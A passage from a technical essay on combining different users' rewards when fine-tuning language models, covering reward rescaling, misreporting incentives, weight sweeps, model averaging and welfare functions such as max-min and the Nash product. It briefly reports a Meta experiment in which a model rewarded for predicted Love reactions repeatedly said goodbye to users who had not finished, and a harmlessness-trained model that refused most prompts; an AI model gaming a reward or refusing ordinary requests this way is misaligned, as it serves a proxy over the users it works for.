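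The last method divides that gain by the largest gain the user could have had. Dividing the return itself by the best return, J/J*, would make the result depend on the zero point. For example, B gives the first user 70% of the best return if the rewards are 10, 7 and 0, but 97% if they are 110, 107 and 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the idea in a safeguard that stops anyone losing more than a chosen fraction of their own maximum. When used to set weights, the method gives more weight to users whom the reference policy already serves well. If the reference policy answered A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the first user could gain at most 0.65 more and the second 9.2. A unit of the first user's reward would then count 14 times as much as a unit of the second's, and the developer would choose A.

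Scaling rewards by equal range, equal variance or share of the best gain is attractive because it removes differences in how sharply users choose, but it also removes differences in how much is at stake for them. A user who hardly cares which response they get is put on the same scale as one whose health depends on the answer. These methods also magnify errors in the estimated rewards of users who choose almost at random.

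### One prompt at a time or all prompts together

A developer can apply these formulas to each prompt separately or use one scale for each user across all prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and on each one the policy can reward only one of two users, leaving the other with 0. On the first prompt, it can give the first user 1 or the second user 10. On the second prompt, it can give the first user 10 or the second user 1. Equal range on each prompt turns all four rewards into 1, so the choices tie. The policy might then favour the first user on the first prompt and the second user on the second, which gives each of them 1 in total, although the opposite choices would give each of them 10.

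Rescaling rewards separately for each prompt can therefore have the same fault as taking turns between A and C. Using a single scale per user avoids this because it preserves the difference between prompts that matter a lot to that user and prompts that matter little.

People normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the learned reward contains a separate arbitrary constant for every prompt, and these constants affect the spread of raw rewards across prompts. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average and then dividing by one overall spread for each user. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* recommends asking people to compare responses to different prompts, because the larger differences between such responses make labels more reliable. A developer could also use these comparisons to learn how the constants are related.

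### Rescaling during training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, already applies equal-variance scaling to rewards, one prompt at a time. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.

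Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace those statistics with the mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ of all the rewards that responses for user group p have earned so far in training:

advantage = (R − μₚ) / σₚ

The system needs to store only three running numbers for each user group. Subtracting μₚ shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally, so it does not change the average direction of training, but dividing by σₚ does. Ignoring the KL penalty and the limits on update size, the method roughly maximises a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, where each group's weight is its share of the training prompts divided by the spread of its rewards.

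Wang and colleagues motivate the change with three user groups whose responses pass a test 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. Under GRPO, the average size of the advantage is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, so the 50% group has the most influence on training. However, if every prompt in a group has that group's pass rate, the new formula produces the same three numbers. The two methods differ only when pass rates vary between prompts within a user group.

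The main experiment used MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people. The language model Qwen3-8B received a user's profile and viewing history and had to pick from several candidates the film the user watched next. The researchers sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
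| Rescaling by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning, which infers each user's preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalised GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Only the last method's improvement over GRPO was statistically significant. Elsewhere the paper reports 63.8% for GRPO and 65.8% for the personalised version on a test with four candidates, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so it depended on meaningful groups.

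The experiment is weak evidence about putting conflicting rewards on one scale. Every user's reward was already in the same units, with 1 for the right film and 0.1 for the right format. The policy also saw the user's profile, so it could help one cluster without hurting another. For a shared policy, dividing each group's rewards by σₚ would shift influence towards groups with less varied rewards, whether or not they had less at stake.

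### Can anyone compare rewards between people?

Every rescaling formula assumes something about how one person's gain compares with another's. Harsanyi, whose theorem leads from expected utility and the Pareto principle to a weighted sum, thought that such comparisons were unavoidable and usually possible. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. The sceptic replies that nobody can observe another person's mind. Harsanyi's answer is that people differ in taste for reasons, such as their genes, education and experience. If one knew all these characteristics and the psychological laws that connect them to satisfaction, a single function would give anyone's utility in any position:

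Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Here Aᵢ stands for the resources available to person i, Rᵢ for that person's psychological characteristics, and V for a function that is the same for everybody. We know V only roughly, so our comparisons between people will often be wrong, especially across cultures, but Harsanyi thinks they are still meaningful. He concedes that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

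Harsanyi also separates two kinds of comparison. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as whether the second user gains more from moving from B to C than the first user loses. Max-min requires comparing levels, because the developer has to identify which user is worst off. A developer who switches from a sum to max-min therefore still has to compare users' utilities, although multiplying the users' returns removes the dependence on units.

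One proposal for a common unit is the economist Francis Edgeworth's just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement that a person can notice. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses this unit to defend comparisons between people. A reward learned with a Bradley-Terry model doesn't measure these increments, although its unit also depends on how reliably someone distinguishes two options. The two differ because a hurried annotator can make mistakes about responses that would affect their happiness a great deal.

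The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to what Harsanyi concluded from his theorem. Under the theorem, the social ranking fits a sum of individual utilities if one chooses the right utility function for each person. But doubling the second user's utilities and halving that user's weight leaves the ranking unchanged. The theorem therefore cannot show that everyone counts equally, so Weymark (2012) calls its conclusions "weighted utilitarian" rules in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

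Their deeper objection is that these utilities summarise choices between lotteries and may not measure well-being. If the rewards in the running example are utilities of this kind, the first user is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. That may be because B is 70% as good for the user as A, or because the user dislikes risk. Suppose each user's well-being is the square of their utility divided by 10. A and C still total 10 each, but B is worth only 4.9 to the first user and 3.6 to the second, so it has the highest total utility but, at 8.5, the lowest total well-being. Harsanyi's theorem supports the sum of utilities, so on this view it doesn't establish utilitarianism, which concerns well-being.

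In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen and Weymark's objection, which assumes that "well-being" already named a precise quantity that utility might fail to match. Greaves argues that before decision theory the word was indeterminate between several possible scales, so Harsanyi was entitled to pick one and ask whether utilitarianism was true on that scale. John Broome and Mathias Risse tried another reply, based on the theory of measurement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) agrees that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but not that it answers the normative question.

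Greaves's defence concerns the scale for a single person, so even if it is right, a developer still has to choose how to convert one person's units into another's. Comparison data cannot determine that rate. A developer could base it on outside evidence of what is at stake, such as whether an answer affects someone's health or only how much they like the prose, but using that evidence requires an ethical judgement.

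### Louder feedback

If larger rewards bring more influence, people have a reason to exaggerate. With equal weights and no rescaling, the second user can double their reported rewards to 0, 12 and 20, which moves the choice from B to C and raises their true reward from 6 to 10. The first user can restore B by doubling their own reported rewards, or get A by multiplying them by more than twice the second user's factor. Neither has a best report, since each gains by exaggerating more than the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a similar result for pooled RLHF, where overstating one's preferences always helps and a larger overstatement helps more.

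Giving every user's rewards an equal range stops users from gaining influence by multiplying their rewards, but they can still misreport where the middle option lies. Suppose the second user has a weight of 0.51. With honest reports, B scores about 6.5 and C scores 5.1, so B wins. If the second user claims that B is worth only 3, B's score falls to just under 5 and C wins.

Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect of their reports. In their setting, people report how much they favour each answer as a probability. One of their examples combines these reports by taking the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescaling. If one person honestly gives the first answer 60% and everyone else gives it 20%, the combined figure is 33%. By claiming 87% instead, that person raises the combined figure to 60%, which matches their true preference.

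Their remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. The system chooses the outcome with the smallest total distance from everyone's reported opinions. Each person then pays for the harm their report does to the others, which is the others' total distance from the chosen outcome minus the smallest total distance the others could have had. Park and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is then each person's best strategy, whatever the others report.

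The same construction works for rewards. In the running example, the first user would get 10 if the second user were absent, but gets 7 from B. The second user is charged the difference of 3 and keeps 6 − 3 = 3. If the second user exaggerated to obtain C, the charge would be 10 and the user would keep nothing. Users cannot gain by misreporting their rewards, because what each user keeps equals the total reward of all users minus an amount that the user cannot affect.

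A charge also needs a unit, and users may value that unit differently. Suppose the second user has plenty of money and minds each unit of the charge only half as much. Getting C then leaves this user with 10 − 5 = 5, while accepting B leaves 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, so the user will report 0, 12 and 20, and the system will choose C. Payments therefore remove the hidden weight on decisive people but add one on people who can easily pay. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) allows a different incentive, in which honest workers gain more influence or payment over time.

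Without payments, preventing people from gaining by misreporting their rewards can greatly reduce total welfare. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. They prove that with k people, any such method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best attainable welfare. Suppose four people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth just under 1 to each. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total of nearly 4, while choosing anyone's favourite gives about 1. A strategyproof method can't reliably find this compromise because of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem: when three or more outcomes are possible, a voting rule that always picks one winner and that nobody can manipulate must follow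 a single voter.

Letting a randomly chosen person decide is also strategyproof, but in the running example this is the coin toss between A and C, which B dominates. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this method lost only a limited fraction of the best attainable welfare on four datasets of real preferences, so the worst case may be uncommon. They also prove that voting on each question is strategyproof if the vote records only which response each person prefers. Such a vote avoids the problem of units by ignoring how strong the preferences are.

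Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. For each feature of a response, such as length or formality, the developer estimates how much each person values it and uses the median value. Someone who already wants more formality than the median cannot move the median by claiming to want even more. Like Zhong and colleagues' method, this one allows for uncertainty by judging each policy by its worst case. With d features and n comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the full range of possible policies.

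This result assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which is often false for text, where adding detail usually adds length. The welfare guarantee also assumes that the median approaches the average as more people take part. As with the sign estimator, that holds when preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If 60% of people value a feature at 1 and 40% value it at −2, the average is −0.2 and the median is 1, however many people take part, so the method adds a feature that lowers average welfare.

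## Choosing fixed weights and training with them

Once the users' rewards are on a common scale, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which the developer would trade one user's reward for the other's. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the developer would take up to 1.5 units from the second user to give the first user 1 more. Choosing this rate without checking the policies it produces is risky, because the policy can stay the same over a wide range of rates and then switch to the opposite one after a small further change.

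### Jumps between policies

In the running example, the best response is C when the first user's weight w is below 4/11, B when w is between 4/11 and 2/3, and A when w is above 2/3. Raising w from 0.40 to 0.65 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.66 to 0.67 cuts the second user's return from 6 to 0. The weights also don't show how much return each user will get. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the users returns of 7 and 6, and so do weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

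A real model answers many prompts, each with its own thresholds, so average returns usually change in smaller steps. The steps become large again when many prompts involve the same trade-off, such as whether to refuse a certain kind of request.

### Ties and Tchebycheff scalarisation

At exactly w = 2/3, A, B and every mixture of them have the same weighted sum, 6.67. Suppose the developer wants a policy that follows A half the time and B the other half, for returns of 8.5 and 3. No weight makes this policy the only optimum. It is optimal at w = 2/3, but training with that weight could just as well end at A, B or any other mixture.

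Tchebycheff scalarisation can tell these mixtures apart. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall,

maxᵢ λᵢ · (Jᵢ* − Jᵢ(π))

where Jᵢ* is the best return that any policy could give user i, and λᵢ is that user's weight. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two options. One is worth 0.2 to the first user and 0.8 to the second, and the other is worth 0.8 and 0.2. If the policy picks the other option with probability p, the users' returns always add up to 1. With equal weights, a weighted sum is therefore the same for every p, and with any other weights it selects one of the two extremes.

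The users' returns fall short of their best by 0.6·(1 − p) and 0.6·p. The larger weighted shortfall is smallest when the two weighted shortfalls are equal, which happens when p = λ₁. A weight of 0.7 on the first user thus gives returns of 0.62 and 0.38, and each weight gives a different pair.

With equal Tchebycheff weights, the policy in the running example chooses B 91% of the time and C 9%, which gives each user 6.36. A weight of about 0.57 on the first user selects B alone, and a weight of about 0.82 selects the even mixture of A and B. These weights set the ratio between the users' shortfalls, not a rate of exchange. For the even mixture, the shortfalls are 1.5 and 7.

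The formula is harder to train with, because the largest shortfall is not a sum of per-step rewards and its gradient changes abruptly when a different user comes to have the largest shortfall. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm instead solves a series of weighted-sum problems. It keeps a second set of weights, which it shifts towards whichever user has the largest weighted shortfall, and it learns each user's own best policy to estimate Jᵢ*. The number of trials it needs to get within ε of the optimum is roughly proportional to 1/ε². Another version explores the environment once and can then compute a policy for any number of weightings without further trials.

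### How the KL penalty changes the result

Most language model training uses a weighted sum with a KL penalty, and the penalty removes both the jumps and the ties. With the combined reward R(y) = Σ wᵢrᵢ(y) in place of a single reward, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, rearrange the formula as R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the training objective, the average of R minus β·KL(π ‖ π₀), turns the objective into

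β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

With a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and equal weights, the combined rewards of A, B and C are 5, 6.5 and 5, and their probabilities are about 0.15, 0.69 and 0.15. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities are 0.77, 0.23 and 0.002, so the second user's return is about 1.4. The table compares the users' returns at several weights.

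| Weight on the first user | Returns without a penalty | Returns with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 and 10 | 1.0 and 9.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 and 10 | 2.4 and 8.6 |
| 0.4 | 7 and 6 | 4.5 and 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 7 and 6 | 6.4 and 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 7 and 6 | 7.7 and 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 10 and 0 | 8.6 and 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 10 and 0 | 9.3 and 1.4 |

Every weight now gives a different policy, but β and the reference policy also affect how reward is divided between the users. With w = 0.6, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the second user's return from 4.2 to 6.0 and lowers the first user's from 7.7 to 7.0. If the reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, equal weights with β = 1 produce returns of 9.0 for the first user and 1.6 for the second, close to what weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce with a uniform reference. A developer should therefore fix β and the reference policy before comparing weights.

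### Combining policies trained for one user each

The formula also connects the shared policy to the policies that would suit each user alone. User i's own optimum is πᵢ(y) = π₀(y)·e^(rᵢ(y)/β)/Zᵢ. Raising each of these to the power wᵢ and multiplying them gives

Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ = π₀(y) · e^(Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β) / constant

because the weights add up to 1. After rescaling, this is π*. The best shared policy is thus a geometric mixture, or weighted geometric mean, of the single-user policies.

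With β = 1, the first user's own policy gives A 95% of the time and B 5%, and the second user's gives C 98% and B 2%. Tossing a coin to choose between these policies almost never produces B and gives the users returns of about 5.0 and 5.1. The geometric mixture with equal weights gives B 69% of the time, for returns of 6.4 and 5.7. It favours B because both policies sometimes give B, while each gives the other user's favourite only about 0.004% of the time.

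In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this relation to combine trained language models without further training. They also prove that some such penalty is necessary. Without one, the first user's model would always answer A and the second's would always answer C, so combining the models could not reveal B. Even with a penalty, the mixture depends on the small probabilities that each model gives to compromises. Accordingly, in the guarantee they prove for imperfect models, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error in any response's log probability.

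### Sweeping the weights

A developer cannot tell from the weights alone what users will get, but can train policies at several weights, measure each user's return on new prompts, and choose among the results. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) describe this as the standard approach in multi-objective reinforcement learning. They object to the amount of training it requires, because a small change in weights can change the solution a great deal, so the grid of weights has to be fine. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two groups, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten.

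An even grid of weights also wastes runs. Without a penalty, the eleven weights from 0 to 1 in the running example produce C four times, B three times and A four times. *Which Preferences to Train On?* cites a 1997 result by Das and Dennis that evenly spaced weights generally give unevenly spaced points on the frontier. *SURF* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight so that the points are evenly spaced.

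With two users, a developer can instead use the results so far to choose each new weight. Training at w = 1 and w = 0 gives A and C, which tie at w = 0.5. Training at that weight gives B, which ties with A at 2/3 and with C at 4/11. If training at those two weights finds nothing that scores higher, the five runs have found every corner of the frontier.

The developer can then use the frontier to choose a weight. A developer who had chosen 0.7 because the first user seemed somewhat more important would see that this leaves the second user with nothing, while a slightly lower weight gives that user 6. A weight near 0.5 is a safer way to get B than 0.66, because small errors in the learned rewards move the thresholds.

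### Cheaper ways to cover the frontier

Rame and colleagues do one training run for each reward instead of one for each weighting. They start every run from the same model, then average the resulting models' parameters in the desired proportions. This "rewarded soup" is a single model, so running it takes no more compute than running an ordinary one, and the developer can change the proportions afterwards without further training.

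There is no general reason why averaging parameters should work. Shi and colleagues note that in a model's attention layers, reversing the signs of two particular matrices leaves the output unchanged, because the model multiplies them together. Averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones would give zeros. They also prove that with the usual KL penalty, the best shared policy need not be among the averages. But Rame and colleagues had already argued that models fine-tuned from a shared starting point tend to stay close enough for averaging to work, and they checked this by experiment.

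They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise text, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared frontiers by measuring the area between each one and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Soups scored 0.367 on news articles, slightly worse than the 0.340 for separate runs at each weighting. On Reddit posts, soups did slightly better than separate runs, scoring 1.176 compared with 1.186.

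Soups perform worse when the rewards conflict more sharply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.5 on helpfulness and −11.8 on harmlessness. The model trained only for harmlessness scored −7.2 on helpfulness and 13.1 on harmlessness, largely because it refused most prompts. Averages of these two models scored worse on both rewards than policies trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards.

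Shi and colleagues combine the single-reward models at decoding time instead of averaging their parameters. At each step, they raise each model's probability for a candidate next token to the power of that model's weight, multiply the results, and pick the token with the highest product. This only approximates the geometric mixture, which applies to whole responses. The models can differ in size, but they must divide text into the same tokens and all fit in memory together.

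Shi and colleagues' method achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging parameters on an assistant task with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. It fell short of separate training runs when balancing harmlessness against humour. In another experiment, they combined a model trained for coding with two larger general models. The combination solved 22% of a set of coding problems when the three had nearly equal weights, 35% when the coding model had a weight of 0.57, and 45% when it had a weight of 0.75. The coding model alone solved 42%. They tried only these three weightings, but a developer who tried just one could miss a much better result.

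The third approach trains one model that receives the weights as an input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) puts them in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and rewards each response with the matching weighted sum. Its system, MAESTRO, also learns which weights to train on, favouring those where the current policy gets the lowest reward. When someone asks which animals to hunt for fun, the trained model lists some if all the weight is on helpfulness, adds a reminder about licences and local laws if the weights are equal, and refuses if all the weight is on harmlessness.

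Eleven separate runs for harmlessness and helpfulness took 101.9 hours on one A100 GPU, or about 9 hours each. The table compares this model with alternatives that need less compute on the same task. Bone Soups also averages parameters, but starts from models trained on mixed rewards. Panacea is an earlier model that takes reward weights as an input but is trained on weights drawn from a fixed distribution.

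| Method | Training hours | Average weighted reward | Weighted reward at the worst-served weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO also matched or exceeded the frontier from the eleven separate runs. Its advantage was smaller for summaries, where Panacea had a higher average and Bone Soups did better at the worst-served weights. Results depended heavily on the reward weights used in training. Training mainly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the frontier collapse for humour and helpfulness. Training near the extremes restored that frontier.

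A developer who needs a shared policy can use such a model to explore the frontier with little compute, then fix the weights in the prompt for everyone. These experiments all traded off qualities of an answer, as scored by reward models, so they don't show how well the approximations work for groups of people who want opposite things. The result from Li and colleagues suggests that parameter averaging would be the least reliable of the three for such groups.

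### A weight sweep with real users

Meta has tested several weights for one reward on its public assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users would give a response a heart emoji, which they call a Love reaction. They trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted Love reactions. Each reward had its own set of prompts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

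| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The trade-off worsened as the weight rose. The first increase in weight gained about 2.4 percentage points of Love reactions for each point of helpfulness lost, and the second gained about 1.5. These rates are rough, because only about one response in a thousand received a Love reaction, and the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 1% to 19%.

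The larger weight also magnified a flaw in the reward. Users often leave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Han and colleagues found that a simple sweep of the weights effectively limited this behaviour, and they judged 0.1 a healthy balance. They suggest that future versions could reward Love reactions only when a response's helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two rewards. The experiment balanced users' reactions with annotators' judgements, so it does not measure how one group of users fares when another gets more weight.

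### When gradients conflict

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps along a gradient, the direction that raises the reward fastest. Each user's reward has its own gradient, and the gradient of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their gradients. *GTA* (2025), which combines two training losses, tests for conflict with a common measure, the cosine of the angle between the gradients. A negative cosine means that a small step along one gradient makes the other objective worse.

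A negative cosine does not mean that every step must hurt someone. Suppose the policy in the running example has one adjustable score for each response and starts with equal probabilities. The gradients with respect to the scores of A, B and C are then

- first user: (1.44, 0.44, −1.89)
- second user: (−1.78, 0.22, 1.56)

The two users' gradients have a cosine of −0.94, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Yet following their equal-weight average, (−0.17, 0.33, −0.17), makes B more likely and raises both users' returns. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined gradient is (0.8, 0.4, −1.2), and following it lowers the second user's return.

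*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a test for whether each user gains or loses that needs only rewards. For a small training step, the change in a user's expected reward is proportional to the covariance between that user's reward and the training signal over the policy's responses. When the signal is the combined reward in the example, equal weights give covariances of 0.67 and 0.33, so both users gain. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 10.8 and −9.6, so the second user loses. A developer can estimate these covariances from a sample of scored responses at any point in training to see which users are losing.

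Some methods change the step when gradients conflict. Multiple-gradient descent chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Each step improves every objective until the gradient's length reaches zero. At that point no small step can help everyone, so the method stops. Where it stops depends on where training began. If the reference policy always answered A, training would leave it unchanged and the second user would get nothing.

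Li and colleagues add that the method improves all objectives at the same rate, even if one is nearly as good as it can be, and that it lets the shortest gradient dominate. To fix this, they first divide each gradient by its length. On Mistral-7B, this raised harmlessness from 5.9 to 7.9 and helpfulness from 7.3 to 7.5. They also tested a version in which the developer multiplies the rescaled gradients by chosen weights. It mostly beat ordinary weighted sums at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. After rescaling, however, the weights are no longer rates of exchange between returns, because each user's influence also depends on the length of their gradient, which changes during training.

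*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* adjusts conflicting gradients while keeping to weights set in advance. It works directly from people's comparisons, without reward models. It reports better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

Other methods give one objective priority. When gradients conflict, *GTA* keeps only the one from reinforcement learning. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) learns user preferences from likes, dislikes and clicks, and restricts the resulting updates to directions that interfere little with accuracy and completeness. Such priorities may be reasonable when one objective is accuracy. But when the objectives are two users' rewards, dropping one user's gradient whenever the two conflict amounts to giving that user zero weight on the steps where the weight matters.

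### Adjusting weights during training

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed weights waste effort on objectives a model has already learned. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared two methods that adjust the weights during training with three sets of fixed weights.

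The first method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a larger factor after the model extends the frontier found so far. The factor is the same for every objective, so the rates of exchange between objectives do not change. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any common factor. The small differences that Lu and colleagues report with GRPO, such as 85.0% accuracy compared with 83.2%, may therefore be due to chance.

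At every step, the second method raises the weight of objectives whose gradients are large and point in the same direction as the other objectives' gradients. The table shows averages over the best checkpoints from training with GRPO.

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed at about 1/3 each | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
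| Fixed at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted from gradients | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The adaptive method shortened answers by about a fifth without losing accuracy. Across three training algorithms, it reached its best results an average of 6.1 steps sooner than fixed weights, which took about 70 steps. The weight on conciseness quickly fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which took longer to learn.

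These gains came from objectives that a model could improve together. When Lu and colleagues tried Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were less accurate, and adjusting the weights helped little. Users with opposing wishes present the same problem, and the method would trade off their rewards according to how their gradients behave. It could lower a group's weight just because that group's reward was easy to learn, regardless of the tradeoff the developer had chosen after looking at the frontier.

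## Definitions of fairness and the weights they imply

A developer who can't settle on weights in advance can start from a definition of a good or fair result. A welfare function is a formula that scores a list of users' returns, for example by their sum, their product or the lowest of them. If the score rises whenever any user's return rises, the policy with the highest score is on the frontier, because a policy that dominated it would score higher. Every policy on the frontier maximises some weighted sum, so choosing a welfare function also means choosing weights. But these weights usually depend on the result, so the developer learns them only after finding the best policy.

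### From a welfare function to weights

Let W be a smooth welfare function and J* the users' returns under its best policy. Because the attainable returns form a convex set, a developer can take a small step from J* towards any other attainable list of returns J. The step changes welfare in proportion to

Σ (∂W/∂Jᵢ) · (Jᵢ − Jᵢ*)

where ∂W/∂Jᵢ is the rate at which welfare rises with user i's return, measured at J*. If this sum were positive, the step would raise welfare and J* would not be the best. So J* maximises the weighted sum in which each user's weight is proportional to ∂W/∂Jᵢ. On a graph, the curve of equal welfare touches the frontier at J*, and the supporting line is its tangent there.

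Suppose the first user in the running example stands for 80% of the population, and the developer multiplies the returns after raising each to the power of its population share:

W = J₁^0.8 · J₂^0.2

The policy that maximizes the welfare function W chooses A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which gives the two users returns of 8 and 4. Log W rises with their returns at rates of 0.8/8 = 0.1 and 0.2/4 = 0.05, so the implied weights are 2/3 and 1/3. At these weights, A, B and every mix of the two have the same weighted sum, so the weights alone can't replace the welfare function in selecting the best mix.

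Some welfare functions have kinks, such as the minimum of two returns, which has one where the returns are equal. At this kink, the weights can be any mixture of the weights on either side, and the slope of the frontier determines which mixture applies.

### Counting people or counting groups

The sum by head count weights each group's return by its share of the population. With shares of 80% and 20%, the policy always answers with A, and the second group gets nothing.

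Harsanyi's main argument for this criterion is that people would choose it if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the population. They would have an 80% chance of being in the first group, so A would give them the highest expected return. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would maximise the lowest return. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Harsanyi's rule treats people equally in advance but doesn't protect anyone from extreme inequality afterwards, while Rawls's protects them from the worst outcomes.

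Giving each group equal weight selects B, which gives returns of 7 and 6. This suits cases where the groups themselves are the parties, such as two countries that jointly own a system. But each member of the smaller group then counts four times as much as each member of the larger one.

With equal weights, either kind of sum also treats returns of 10 and 0 as no worse than 5 and 5. People who object often cite the Pigou-Dalton principle that welfare should rise when some reward moves from a better-off user to a worse-off one without reversing their order.

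### Max-min and leximin

Max-min scores a policy by the lowest return any user gets, W = min(J₁, J₂). In the running example, the best policy under max-min mixes 10/11 B with 1/11 C, which gives both users 6.36. The implied weights are 4/11 and 7/11, at which B and C have equal weighted sums. Group sizes have no effect, so the result would be the same even if the second group were 2% of the population.

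The main argument for max-min is that no other policy gives its worst-off group a higher return. But max-min doesn't distinguish returns of 3 and 5 from returns of 3 and 9. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest returns, and so on. Its solutions are therefore always Pareto optimal, whereas some max-min solutions are not.

A group that gets little reward from any option can largely determine the policy under both criteria. Suppose a third group values A and B at 1 and C at 1.1. The max-min policy then chooses C 89% of the time and A the rest. Compared with the earlier mixture, this raises the third group's return from 1.01 to 1.09 and lowers the first group's from 6.36 to 1.09. The implied weights are about 0.01 for the first group, 0 for the second and 0.99 for the third.

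If the third group valued all three responses at exactly 1, leximin would again give each of the other groups 6.36. A difference of 0.1, which could easily be an error in a learned reward, therefore greatly changes the result. Comparing each group's return with the best it could attain avoids this problem, because the third group always gets at least 91% of its best.

### The Nash product

The Nash product multiplies the users' returns, as in the example that gave returns of 8 and 4. Without population shares as exponents, B has the highest product, 42. Each user's weight is proportional to 1/Jᵢ, so a user with half the return of another gets twice the weight.

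The strongest formal argument for it comes from Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They require a welfare function to satisfy four conditions:

- It rises whenever one user gains and nobody loses.
- It gives the same score if users swap returns, a property called anonymity.
- Its ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each user's returns under them.
- If one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good.

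They prove that, with at least four actions available in each state, only the Nash product and formulas that rank policies identically meet all four conditions. The condition on ratios rules out max-min and the plain sum, because doubling one user's rewards can change which policy scores highest under either. With the product, doubling one user's rewards doubles every policy's score, so their ranking stays the same.

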